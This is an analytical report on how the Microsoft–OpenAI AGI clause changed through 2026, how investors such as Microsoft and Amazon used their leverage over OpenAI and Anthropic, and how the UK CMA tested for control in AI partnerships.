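OpenAI announced its deal with Amazon on 27 February 2026. In a joint statement that day, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. They did not publish the definition. OpenAI had by then replaced the capped-profit structure behind the $100 billion figure, so it is unclear whether the panel would have applied a profit test.

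Two months later, the amendment of 27 April removed the clause. It requires OpenAI to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The companies used that phrase only about the payments, but they also gave Microsoft's licence a fixed term through 2032 with no condition about AGI. Willison, Foley and The Decoder all read the amendment as ending the clause.

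The announcement does not mention the expert panel or the compute thresholds. The panel has no announced purpose left, since neither the payments nor the licence depends on its finding. The thresholds applied until OpenAI declared AGI, so if the companies kept them but dropped the process for declaring it, Microsoft could face a limit with no clear end date. The companies may equally have removed the thresholds without announcing it.

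### One declaration under each version

Suppose OpenAI sells an older model through Azure and has just finished a much stronger one. On 1 March its board declares that the new model is AGI. The table shows what would follow under each version of the terms. The first two rows use the narrower reading of the clause, under which Microsoft keeps technology from before AGI.

| Terms in force | What Microsoft keeps | What Microsoft loses | Who can contest the declaration |
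|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The older model | The new model and later ones | Microsoft, by suing OpenAI |
| 2023 | Both models, if the profit test applies and OpenAI fails it | The new model and later ones, if OpenAI passes the test | Microsoft, by disputing the profit forecast or suing |
| October 2025 | Both models through 2032, with safety guardrails for the new one | Exclusivity, research methods and further revenue share, once the panel agrees | The panel, which must verify the declaration |
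| April 2026 | Both models through 2032, and a capped revenue share through 2030 | Nothing | Nobody needs to, because the declaration has no announced effect |

Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI could have withheld the new model from Microsoft on 1 March, and Microsoft would have had to sue for access. The lawsuit could have taken years, and even if Microsoft eventually won, it would have gone without the model in the meantime. Microsoft could have asked for an order preserving its access during the case, but it would have had to persuade a judge before the main evidence was heard.

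Under the October 2025 terms, a declaration of AGI on 1 March would have taken nothing from Microsoft that day. Microsoft would have kept its exclusivity, research rights and revenue share until the panel verified the declaration, in September if that took six months. But the compute thresholds applied only until AGI was "declared". Read literally, the terms could have let Microsoft begin larger training runs with OpenAI's technology on 1 March.

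Microsoft would have kept its shares in OpenAI under either of the last two versions, because the announced terms don't make its ownership depend on AGI.

### Whether the clause was a real safeguard

The 2019 version let the non-profit withhold AGI from Microsoft, even if Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's money and all its servers. Few investors would accept such a term, since AGI was the system both companies hoped to build. The protection did not depend on OpenAI owning more shares than Microsoft or on a regulator stepping in. It substantially limited the risk that one of the world's largest companies would acquire AGI through an ordinary commercial contract.

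The AGI clause protected the public from Microsoft but not from OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that non-profit groups opposing OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 argued that the company had drifted from its mission and put shipping products ahead of safety. If they were right, the clause would have left AGI under the sole control of a company that did not prioritize safety. The clause also did not cover AGI built by anyone else, including Google or Anthropic.

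The clause was also hard to enforce. When OpenAI was training its models on Azure, it could have withdrawn Microsoft's permission to use a new system, but it would have had to rely on Microsoft to comply and delete any copies of the weights.

The profit test weakened the safeguard further. It protected Microsoft's expected return better than it protected the public, because a system can be dangerous long before it is profitable. If OpenAI had built a model that could do most of the company's research and kept it for internal use, the model might have greatly sped up the development of stronger systems without earning any money from customers. OpenAI could then have struggled to show that the model met the financial condition, even though the non-profit was supposed to control exactly this kind of system.

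By October 2025 the clause no longer kept AGI from Microsoft. It still affected the balance between the two companies, because it determined whether Microsoft's rights were exclusive, how long Microsoft could use research methods, and when OpenAI's payments stopped.

### A threat with costs for both sides

The clause was more effective as a bargaining threat than in actual use, because OpenAI could gain from the threat without declaring AGI. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman believed OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it. Microsoft could have sued OpenAI for acting in bad faith, but Windows Central pointed out that a lawsuit might leave Microsoft stuck in court.

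Even a small chance of losing access could have justified a large concession. Suppose Microsoft valued its rights to OpenAI's future models at $60 billion and saw a 10 percent chance that OpenAI would declare AGI and win in court. Its expected loss would be $6 billion, so it would gain by giving up anything worth less than that to remove the risk.

But OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. Major decisions required approval from partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft's 2019 investment made up 85 percent of the limited partners' contributions, according to GeekWire. This let Microsoft withhold its consent in 2025 while it sought to remove the AGI clause.

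The clause gave OpenAI a real threat against Microsoft, but it also made the company harder to invest in. An investor who may lose access to the technology just when the company is most successful will offer less money or demand other protections. That may explain why OpenAI itself, according to Windows Central, had wanted to scrap the clause to extend its ties with Microsoft. In October 2025, OpenAI gave up most of this leverage in exchange for an agreement that let it restructure and raise money.

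### Whether anyone could have applied the definition

OpenAI's charter definition of AGI does not specify how to count "most economically valuable work". If desk work accounted for 60 percent of all wages and physical work for 40 percent, a model that outperformed people at four-fifths of desk work but at no physical work would cover 48 percent of work by value, just short of most. If the board counted only desk work, the same model would cover 80 percent and qualify.

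The definition also leaves out cost and reliability. A model might beat an accountant on most tasks but cost more, or occasionally make a mistake that no accountant would. Two honest experts could test the same system and disagree about whether it had outperformed people.

Courts can apply vague contract terms such as "material" breach and "reasonable efforts" because they have earlier cases to guide them, but there are no earlier cases on AGI. The profit test replaced some of that uncertainty with a number, though the number didn't measure whether a system was AGI. The panel solved the practical problem better, because the companies could accept its decision even if other experts disagreed. However, neither the public nor OpenAI's other investors could see the standard it would use.

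The lack of an agreed test for AGI was therefore a much stronger objection to the original clause than to the revised one, because the original let OpenAI decide a question worth billions of dollars to itself. This objection explains why Microsoft wanted a neutral judge, but not why, six months after agreeing to have one, both companies removed the clause.

### What each company gained by removing it

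Microsoft gained certainty because a declaration of AGI can no longer change its licence or end its revenue share. Under the October terms, a finding of AGI in 2027 could have stopped new payments three years before the current end date of 2030.

OpenAI lost that chance to end the payments early, but it can now sell API access through other clouds without first persuading a panel that it has reached AGI. The companies agreed to this along with the non-exclusive licence and the payment cap, so OpenAI immediately got much of what a finding of AGI would have given it. It can also call a model AGI in public without starting a contract dispute.

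Microsoft and OpenAI had less reason to fight over AGI by then. Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Foley, saw the amendment as partly an acknowledgement that neither company was clearly in the lead any more. Microsoft was working with Anthropic and was free to build its own systems, so it now had alternatives if it lost OpenAI's AGI.

The companies announced no replacement for the original safeguard. The OpenAI Foundation still appoints OpenAI's board, so the non-profit can influence which models OpenAI develops and releases. But no published term lets the Foundation withdraw a released model from Microsoft's licence for being too powerful. The October guardrails might still apply to such a model, if the companies kept them.

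OpenAI's remaining way to limit Microsoft's access to a powerful model may be to keep the model internal, which would also keep it from everyone else. This would work only if the contract still treats internal models as research methods, to which Microsoft's rights end by 2030. OpenAI's managers and board would make the decision, without the outside experts who would have examined a declaration of AGI under the October terms.

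The non-exclusive licence reduces the risk that Microsoft alone will hold OpenAI's strongest models, but only by letting more companies hold them. The 2019 clause would have prevented any investor from holding AGI.

### Whether Amazon's investment depended on AGI

In February 2026 The Information reported that part of Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or listing its shares. Amazon would pay $15 billion first and another $35 billion, in its words, "when certain conditions are met".

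Amazon's regulatory filings confirm the listing condition. GeekWire found that Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares if OpenAI notified it of a confidential filing for a stock market listing. A second trigger, a "Mandatory Funding Event", would have required Amazon to pay within five business days, but its definition is hidden in the public copy. The Verge and others speculated that the event was AGI.

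Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". This is weaker evidence against the report than it first appears, because a deal could require a payment at AGI without stopping there. The suspected term in Amazon's contract would have forced Amazon to pay, whereas Microsoft's clause would have taken rights away from Microsoft at AGI.

Amazon could also buy the remaining shares without waiting for either trigger, and its obligation to buy them would have expired at the end of 2028 if neither had happened. If AGI was the hidden trigger, OpenAI would have had a new financial reason to claim it had reached AGI, since Amazon would then have owed up to $35 billion within days.

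Amazon paid early, investing $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Amazon gave no reason for the payment. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, 张's Chinese-language account of Financial Times reporting, describes the other condition as a major technical breakthrough and says that OpenAI had not met it either. Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April, according to the same account, and now owns about 5 percent of OpenAI.

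## How the investors used their leverage in disputes

Microsoft had strong contractual rights over OpenAI for most of their partnership, but it rarely got everything it wanted when the two companies disagreed. Amazon and Google have fewer formal rights over Anthropic, and there is much less evidence of how they have used them. The table lists the main disputes and episodes on the public record.

| Date | Companies | Lever | Outcome |
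|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Microsoft–OpenAI | Offer to hire Sam Altman and OpenAI's staff | Altman returned after four days |
| 2023 and 2024 | Microsoft–OpenAI | Consent rights over OpenAI's deals | One collaboration failed, while a deal with Apple went ahead |
| Late 2024 to October 2025 | Microsoft–OpenAI | Consent to OpenAI's restructuring | OpenAI restructured, and both companies made concessions |
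| February to April 2026 | Microsoft–OpenAI and Amazon | Reported threat to sue over Azure's exclusivity | Exclusivity ended without a lawsuit |
| February to August 2026 | Amazon, Google and Microsoft–Anthropic | Sales of Claude and contacts with the US government | Anthropic kept its restrictions on military use and won in court |
| June 2026 | Amazon–Anthropic | A warning to US officials | Anthropic took two models offline |

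### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 without consulting Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and only cloud supplier. It told Microsoft less than an hour before the public announcement. Nadella later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had not known about the dismissal in advance, Courthouse News reported. The CMA found that the board's reasons had nothing to do with Microsoft.

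Microsoft quickly prepared to take in OpenAI's executives and much of its staff if the crisis got worse, according to The American Bazaar. On the evening of 19 November, it announced it had hired Altman to lead a new research laboratory. The next day, a large majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On the morning of 21 November, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, confirmed that the company would hire any of them. That evening, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that two of the directors who had dismissed him would leave.

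Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign much easier to carry out. People who resign in protest usually lose their salary and their project, but Microsoft could give these employees jobs, servers and a licence to the technology they had been working on. Another rich company could have matched the salaries, but it could not have offered the licence.

The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff also played an important part. If most employees had accepted his dismissal, Microsoft could have hired Altman and a few colleagues, and the board could have stood by its decision. The speed of his return led to claims that Microsoft controlled OpenAI without a board seat, but if it had, it could have prevented the dismissal, or at least reversed it without help.

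Microsoft also tried to influence who joined the new board. In a text conversation with Nadella and Altman, Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, GeekWire reported, citing a trial exhibit. Nadella acknowledged in court that he opposed her because of her ties to Google, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. Nadella supported Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Altman had suggested and who joined the board in 2024, according to Parameter.

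Greene got neither of the seats that OpenAI filled that month. Both results matched Microsoft's wishes, but Altman may have wanted the same people. The CMA found that Microsoft gave its views on the new board only through Altman, and that its role was not decisive. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

People Matters reported that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He had reason to play down Microsoft's role, since the company was a defendant in the case. But the CMA read internal documents from the time and came to a similar view, describing Microsoft as an influential actor rather than the driver of events.

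Microsoft also had a lot to lose. Nadella testified that by investing in OpenAI, Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency" on it, according to GeekWire. Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. Cutting off OpenAI's servers would have damaged Microsoft's own products, and the CMA mentions no such threat in its published account. The directors must still have known that ChatGPT could not run without Microsoft.

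Microsoft helped overturn a board decision that most of OpenAI's staff also opposed, so the episode does not show that Microsoft could have imposed a decision on a board and staff who agreed with each other.

### OpenAI's deals with other companies

In the first half of 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company apparently built its own product using OpenAI's API. Microsoft lost little, because the API ran on Azure and Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's revenue.

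The CMA removed the other company's name and most of the details from its published decision, so readers cannot tell whether Microsoft refused consent, set conditions or discouraged the plan. The CMA discussed the case as evidence about Microsoft's consent rights, which suggests that Microsoft's attitude affected the result.

Apple approached OpenAI in the same period about putting ChatGPT features on its devices. The CMA wrote that Microsoft "seems to have been content" with a deal between the two companies. Microsoft later cited the Apple partnership as proof of OpenAI's independence, but this is weak proof because Microsoft does not appear to have opposed the deal. Apple does not rent out computing power as Microsoft does, so the deal posed little threat to Azure.

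To persuade a regulator that it did not control OpenAI, Microsoft chose examples of OpenAI acting against Microsoft's commercial interests. In August 2023, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which directly targeted Microsoft's business customers. In May 2024, it connected ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as to Microsoft's competing service, OneDrive.

In the second half of 2024, OpenAI decided not to pursue another plan, the details of which the CMA redacted from its published text. If OpenAI dropped the plan because it expected Microsoft to object, then Microsoft influenced the decision without having to refuse anything, and outsiders would see only that OpenAI had changed its mind.

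The CMA found that Microsoft's conduct as OpenAI's compute supplier had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. The published text does not describe that conduct.

Early in the investigation, both companies described the consent rights to the CMA in similar terms. The CMA then found "numerous instances" in their internal documents that apparently contradicted this description. It removed both the description and the instances, so readers can't tell how often Microsoft blocked a deal.

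### Consent to OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI also changed its account of Microsoft's power. It first told the CMA that Microsoft could neither control nor materially influence its policy. By September 2024, it was describing several ways Microsoft could put pressure on it. In October, it said that Microsoft had an incentive to use OpenAI's proposed restructuring to gain more influence. OpenAI now needed an agreement with Microsoft, so it had a reason to make Microsoft look powerful to a regulator that might intervene.

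The OpenAI non-profit announced the restructuring plan on 27 December 2024, and the company completed the change on 28 October 2025. The CMA described the right Microsoft could use in the restructuring talks as a financial investor protection. Such rights normally stop a company from reorganising its ownership at an investor's expense. But OpenAI wanted to restructure to raise money on more conventional terms, and Microsoft could ask for changes to unrelated parts of the partnership in return for its consent.

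Microsoft could use its right to refuse OpenAI's restructuring to bargain over the rest of the partnership. Suppose restructuring was worth $40 billion to OpenAI. If OpenAI believed that Microsoft would otherwise refuse, it would gain by offering any concession that cost it less than that, such as a longer licence or a larger purchase of cloud services.

However, Microsoft would also have lost by refusing the restructuring. Its investment gave it a capped share of OpenAI's profits, which restructuring could turn into ordinary, uncapped shares. Microsoft had recognised about $9.5 billion in revenue from the partnership by March 2025, according to a deposition that People Matters cited, and a lasting breakdown would have put later revenue at risk. OpenAI therefore had reason to doubt that Microsoft would refuse permanently.

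In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive conduct and asking US authorities to review the contract. The report is plausible, because OpenAI had already described Microsoft's leverage over it to the UK regulator. But a competition case can take years, and OpenAI still depended on Microsoft for much of its compute. The threat was probably more useful for getting Microsoft to compromise than for getting out of the contract.

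No complaint became public before Microsoft and OpenAI settled in October 2025. OpenAI got its new structure and more freedom to buy compute, while Microsoft got shares, a longer licence and a large Azure commitment. Microsoft's consent right gave it bargaining power, but it was not the only reason for the ten-month wait, because OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

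### Amazon's deal with OpenAI

Amazon's plan to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, announced on 27 February 2026, conflicted with Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API. OpenAI agreed to make AWS the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents, and to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium capacity. Claw Times, citing WinBuzzer, put the new purchases from AWS at $100 billion over eight years, on top of an earlier $38 billion contract. Together, the two would be more than half the size of OpenAI's October 2025 commitment to Azure.

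Whether the deal broke Microsoft's contract depended on the difference between "stateless" and "stateful" services. A stateless API does not retain earlier requests, so a company using a model to handle an insurance claim has to resend the relevant history with each question. A stateful service stores the history, files and unfinished tasks, so an agent can continue the claim the next day.

*Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?* (Jackson, 2026) reported that Amazon and OpenAI had said the stateful service they were building together worked around Microsoft's contract. But Microsoft could argue that the service in effect gave AWS customers access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could reply that customers were buying a complete service instead of an API.

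Microsoft may have weakened its own position on the day of the announcement. In a joint statement, it and OpenAI said that Azure remained the exclusive provider of "stateless OpenAI APIs", a line Microsoft quoted again in March, according to Carey (2026) in *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*. The October 2025 announcement had used the broader term "API products", so OpenAI could cite the newer wording as evidence that the restriction did not cover stateful services.

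On 18 March, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). Claw Times repeated a quotation from an unnamed person at Microsoft: "We know our contract. We will sue them if they breach it." Publicly, Microsoft said it was confident that OpenAI would meet its obligations, according to Business Today's *Microsoft weighs legal action over OpenAI-AWS deal* (2026). SQ Magazine reported that OpenAI believed there was no breach and that all three companies were trying to avoid court.

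A lawsuit would have been awkward for Microsoft, which owned about a quarter of OpenAI. Winning might have preserved some Azure sales but harmed OpenAI, whose shares and cloud purchases were worth far more to Microsoft than those sales. Microsoft would also have had to wait for a ruling while Amazon and OpenAI built up their business, unless a judge ordered them to stop in the meantime.

OpenAI and Amazon also had a reason to settle, because few large companies would want to build on Frontier if a court might later order it off AWS. Amazon reportedly agreed to pay in full only if OpenAI first renegotiated with Microsoft, which would have put pressure on OpenAI to get the restriction removed.

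Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on 27 April, 40 days after a report of a possible lawsuit. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity in return for better payment terms. Directions on Microsoft noted that Microsoft never took legal action. No court ruled on the stateful service, so it is still unknown who was right about the contract.

Microsoft used its exclusivity to get OpenAI to change several other terms, but it did not keep Amazon out. By spring 2026, OpenAI had other suppliers and investors, and Microsoft had more to gain from giving up exclusivity on favorable terms than from enforcing it.

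### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic did not allow the US military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, after talks failed, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

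Such a designation keeps a company's products out of sensitive military systems. Hegseth claimed it would also force government contractors to stop using Claude anywhere in their business, but Anthropic said he had no power to require this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the US government, so they could lose contracts if Hegseth retaliated against them for defending Anthropic.

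Amazon was particularly exposed to the dispute because Anthropic had done its classified work through Amazon's cloud and was the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that when the dispute came up in a meeting between Hegseth and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side. On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI agreed its own classified deal with the Pentagon and Amazon announced its investment in OpenAI, so Amazon also stood to gain from Anthropic's main competitor.

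Amazon gave Anthropic some indirect support through the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI. In a letter on 4 March, the group wrote that it was concerned about the use of such a designation in a contract dispute, but it did not name Anthropic. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed the matter with Jassy, but not what either man said.

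Other investors were more open about wanting a compromise. Several told Reuters that they supported Anthropic but wished Amodei had cultivated Pentagon officials instead of antagonising them. Some contacted people they knew in the Trump administration. They also recognised that if Amodei gave in, he could alienate employees and customers who admired his position. The six investors who spoke to Mathews (2026) for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* disagreed about whether Anthropic was right, so its shareholders were not united.

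The three cloud providers helped Anthropic most by continuing to sell Claude. They said in early March that it would stay available for work outside defence, as *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reported. Nearly half of Anthropic's 2025 sales had come through Amazon and Google, so if they had accepted Hegseth's broader claim, Anthropic could have lost much of its revenue within weeks. The providers would also have lost fees and disappointed their own customers, so their decision does not prove they supported Anthropic's restrictions.

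Microsoft, which had a much smaller stake than Amazon or Google, went further. On 10 March, Microsoft (2026) submitted a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit asking the court to block the designation temporarily. The government had given itself six months to stop using Claude but had given contractors no transition period. Microsoft had built Claude into products it sold to the military and would have had to start changing them immediately. Microsoft also wrote that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or be able to start a war on its own, which was close to Anthropic's position.

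The court temporarily blocked the supply chain risk designation on 26 March. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled it "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label* noted that the department could still choose other suppliers and that a related case in Washington was still undecided.

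### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon set off a second dispute between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model to get around those safeguards, and told Anthropic. Jassy then mentioned it on a call with White House officials on 11 June. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the officials encouraged him to speak to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did so that day.

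The next day, the government told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and gave it 90 minutes to comply. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its underlying model, Mythos 5, without government approval. Anthropic could not effectively check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m. A week after the warning, both were still offline and Anthropic was negotiating with the government.

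Amazon's motives are uncertain. Herrera and Nolan wrote that events began almost by accident, during a call scheduled for something else. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about other labs' models. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) cited an unnamed source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of Fable, though it was unclear whether officials had requested the tests. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reported that executives at several other companies had also given warnings.

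Amazon had good reason not to want a shutdown, because it owned a large stake in Anthropic and earned fees from selling Claude. But Jassy almost certainly knew about the hostility between Anthropic and the administration, so he could have foreseen that officials might react strongly. Amazon took no prominent part in the negotiations that followed.

Amazon did not need its shares or contracts to find and report the jailbreak, because Fable 5 was publicly available and any skilled customer might have found it. But a warning from Amazon carried more weight than one from most customers would have. David Sacks, a White House adviser, described the source of the warning as a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government. Amazon had no known contractual right to take the model off the market. The government made that decision, and Amazon's warning contributed to it.

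### Why silence is weak evidence

None of the accounts by Reuters, Albergotti, Mathews, or Herrera and Nolan describes Amazon or Google threatening to withhold compute, money or sales from Anthropic. The coverage of the Pentagon dispute contains little about Google beyond its assurance to customers that Claude would remain available.

Investors may have applied pressure that no one reported. One investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing about the Pentagon dispute, and another feared that speaking up would make things worse. Their public silence is therefore weak evidence of what they told Anthropic or the government in private. Executives could also apply pressure by phone, leaving no written record.

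The CMA's investigation and Musk's lawsuit revealed many of Microsoft's private dealings with OpenAI. Without them, outsiders would probably not know about the failed collaboration of 2023 or Microsoft's objections to Greene. Far fewer of Amazon's and Google's private messages with Anthropic are public, so a similar episode there could easily have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic's conduct in the Pentagon dispute is stronger evidence. It kept its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons even though Amazon, its largest cloud partner, would not defend it to Hegseth and several investors wanted a compromise. Amazon either did not try to change the restrictions or did not succeed. But the restrictions did not threaten Amazon's main business, and Anthropic might respond differently if Amazon objected to a plan to move work from Amazon's Trainium chips to another company's.

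## How the UK authority tested for control

Under merger law, the CMA, the UK's merger regulator, can review a deal only if one company has gained a new level of control over another. It therefore had to judge Microsoft's power over OpenAI as a whole, whereas disputes show what an investor could achieve on particular occasions. Between May 2024 and March 2025, the CMA decided five cases about AI partnerships and hires. Outsiders can apply the same method to other partnerships, but with less certainty because they cannot demand the companies' internal documents.

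### The three levels of control

| Level in UK law | What the investor can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material influence | Affect the company's policy without deciding it | A supplier whose consent the company needs before it signs certain deals |
| De facto control | Decide the company's policy without a majority of votes | A shareholder with 40 percent who wins every vote because few others take part |
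| Controlling interest | Decide the company's policy by legal right | A shareholder with 60 percent of the votes |

"Policy" means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial goals. A right to approve where a laboratory sells its models therefore matters more than a right to inspect its accounts.

The CMA looks at votes and board seats. A UK company needs 75 percent of the votes cast to pass a special resolution, such as a change to its constitution, so an investor with more than 25 percent can block one. A smaller stake can be enough if some other shareholders don't vote. If shareholders normally cast 80 percent of all votes, an investor with 21 percent of all votes has about 26 percent of the votes cast.

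Other evidence includes financial dependence and the investor's expertise. The law firm Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?* points out that directors may follow an expert investor's advice more often than its stake would justify. The CMA may also consider whether a company avoids certain strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with the investor, which can give the investor influence even if it never uses a veto.

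The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains that a contract for compute or distribution can give the supplier material influence over an AI laboratory if the laboratory comes to depend on it. Exclusivity and restrictions on how the laboratory sells its own technology make this more likely.

There is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, and each covers a range. The CMA puts the substance of a relationship ahead of its legal form, so it compares the contracts with how the companies behave. In practice, the method has six steps:

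1. List every way the investor could affect the company's policy, including votes, board seats, money, compute, licences and consent rights.
2. Check what the contracts allow, then look for evidence of how the investor has used its position.
3. Weigh all the evidence together and decide which level of control it supports.
4. Compare that level with the one the investor held before. Only a new or higher level counts as a merger.
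5. Check that the deal is large enough and recent enough for the CMA to review.
6. Only then assess whether the deal harms competition.

Under the 2024 rules, a deal was large enough for the CMA to review if the target company's UK turnover exceeded £70 million, or if the two companies together supplied at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK and the deal increased that share. The CMA has four months to act from the deal's completion or from when the important facts become public, whichever is later.

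### What the CMA found about Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA announced its decision on 5 March 2025 and published the full text on 15 April. It had started investigating because Microsoft supported Altman's return in November 2023.

Microsoft had few formal governance rights. It could not appoint directors, and its voting rights were of a kind that typically protects a financial investor. But internal documents showed that Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers, and the CMA found that it had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy.

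That influence had limits by early 2025. The non-profit's board had grown from four directors in December 2023 to ten, and Altman was the only director who worked for OpenAI. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, so it depended less on Microsoft's money.

Microsoft had stronger influence through its supply of compute. OpenAI's demand for compute had grown rapidly while Microsoft was its exclusive supplier. This let Microsoft put "significant pressure" on OpenAI and could make OpenAI less willing to act independently. The CMA still rated this influence as high after the companies loosened the exclusivity in January 2025.

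Microsoft also had influence through its exclusive licence and its right to refuse consent to some of OpenAI's commercial plans. But OpenAI developed its models independently and pursued some business that did not serve Microsoft's interests.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. The CMA relied on examples of OpenAI finding other compute suppliers, new investors and outside partners. The law firm Macfarlanes expects such examples to be important evidence in future cases. That could encourage investors to give way in a few visible disagreements with an AI laboratory while keeping their influence over its most important decisions.

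The finding is still fairly strong evidence against de facto control. At this early stage, the CMA needed only to believe that Microsoft "may" have gained control, and it did not believe this after reading internal documents from both companies.

### Why the CMA could not go further

Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and had not gained de facto control. In legal terms there was no new merger, so the CMA had no power to review the partnership.

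The CMA could not challenge the influence Microsoft gained in 2019 because the four-month time limit had passed. If that period began when the companies announced the investment in July 2019, it ended that November. The CMA had not investigated at the time because the AI sector was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK.

In February 2023, Microsoft sent the CMA a note about the new $10 billion agreements. The CMA again decided not to investigate, reasoning that Microsoft had probably held material influence since 2019 and that the new agreements had not changed this.

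Microsoft acknowledged its influence over OpenAI in a submission to the CMA in May 2024. The admission helped Microsoft's case. If Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, the CMA could act only by showing that this influence had since grown into full control of OpenAI's policy, which is much harder to prove.

Amazon, by contrast, consistently denied having material influence over Anthropic. Its investment was recent, so admitting influence could have helped the CMA establish that a merger had taken place. Each company's position suited its legal interests, so neither is strong evidence by itself.

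The CMA never decided whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI harmed competition. It had been concerned that Microsoft could keep OpenAI's models from competing cloud providers and software companies. A bank that wanted those models might then choose Azure over AWS, even if it otherwise preferred AWS. The CMA was also concerned about competition between Microsoft's and OpenAI's models and chatbots, and about the market for AI compute, where OpenAI was an important customer.

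Without jurisdiction, the CMA could not take these concerns further. It wrote that its decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise", so reports that it approved or cleared the partnership are misleading.

### What difference the January 2025 contract made

The CMA reached its conclusion "particularly in light of recent developments" that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft's compute. Both companies had discussed these changes with the CMA in October 2024. On 13 January, Microsoft argued to the CMA that it was no longer OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier in practice. Microsoft announced the changes on 21 January, six weeks before the decision.

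Macfarlanes suggests that the companies may have changed some terms in response to the investigation. The timing is consistent with this, and Microsoft used the new terms in its defence. But OpenAI's growing need for compute explains the changes equally well, and the CMA linked them to that need.

The CMA tested whether Microsoft had de facto control over OpenAI in March 2025. Neither the CMA nor anyone else has ruled separately on 2023 or 2024, when Microsoft's exclusivity was strongest. A company can therefore improve its position by loosening a contract before the CMA decides. In this case the loosening lasted, since Microsoft gave up its remaining right of first refusal in October 2025.

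### How the other cases ended

| Decision | Companies | Legal step that decided the case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Microsoft–Mistral | Material influence | Microsoft had none, so there was no merger |
| 4 September 2024 | Microsoft–Inflection | Effect on competition | There was a merger, but no realistic prospect of substantial harm |
| 27 September 2024 | Amazon–Anthropic | Turnover and share of supply | The deal was too small, and the CMA did not decide on influence |
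| 19 November 2024 | Google–Anthropic | Material influence | Google had none, so there was no merger |
| 5 March 2025 | Microsoft–OpenAI | Change in the level of control | Microsoft had material influence since 2019 but no de facto control |

Mistral, a French AI lab, was the simplest case. Microsoft had invested €15 million in bonds that would convert to less than 1 percent of the company. Azure supplied a fairly small part of Mistral's compute, other platforms also sold its models, and the compute and distribution contracts gave Microsoft no right to veto Mistral's plans.

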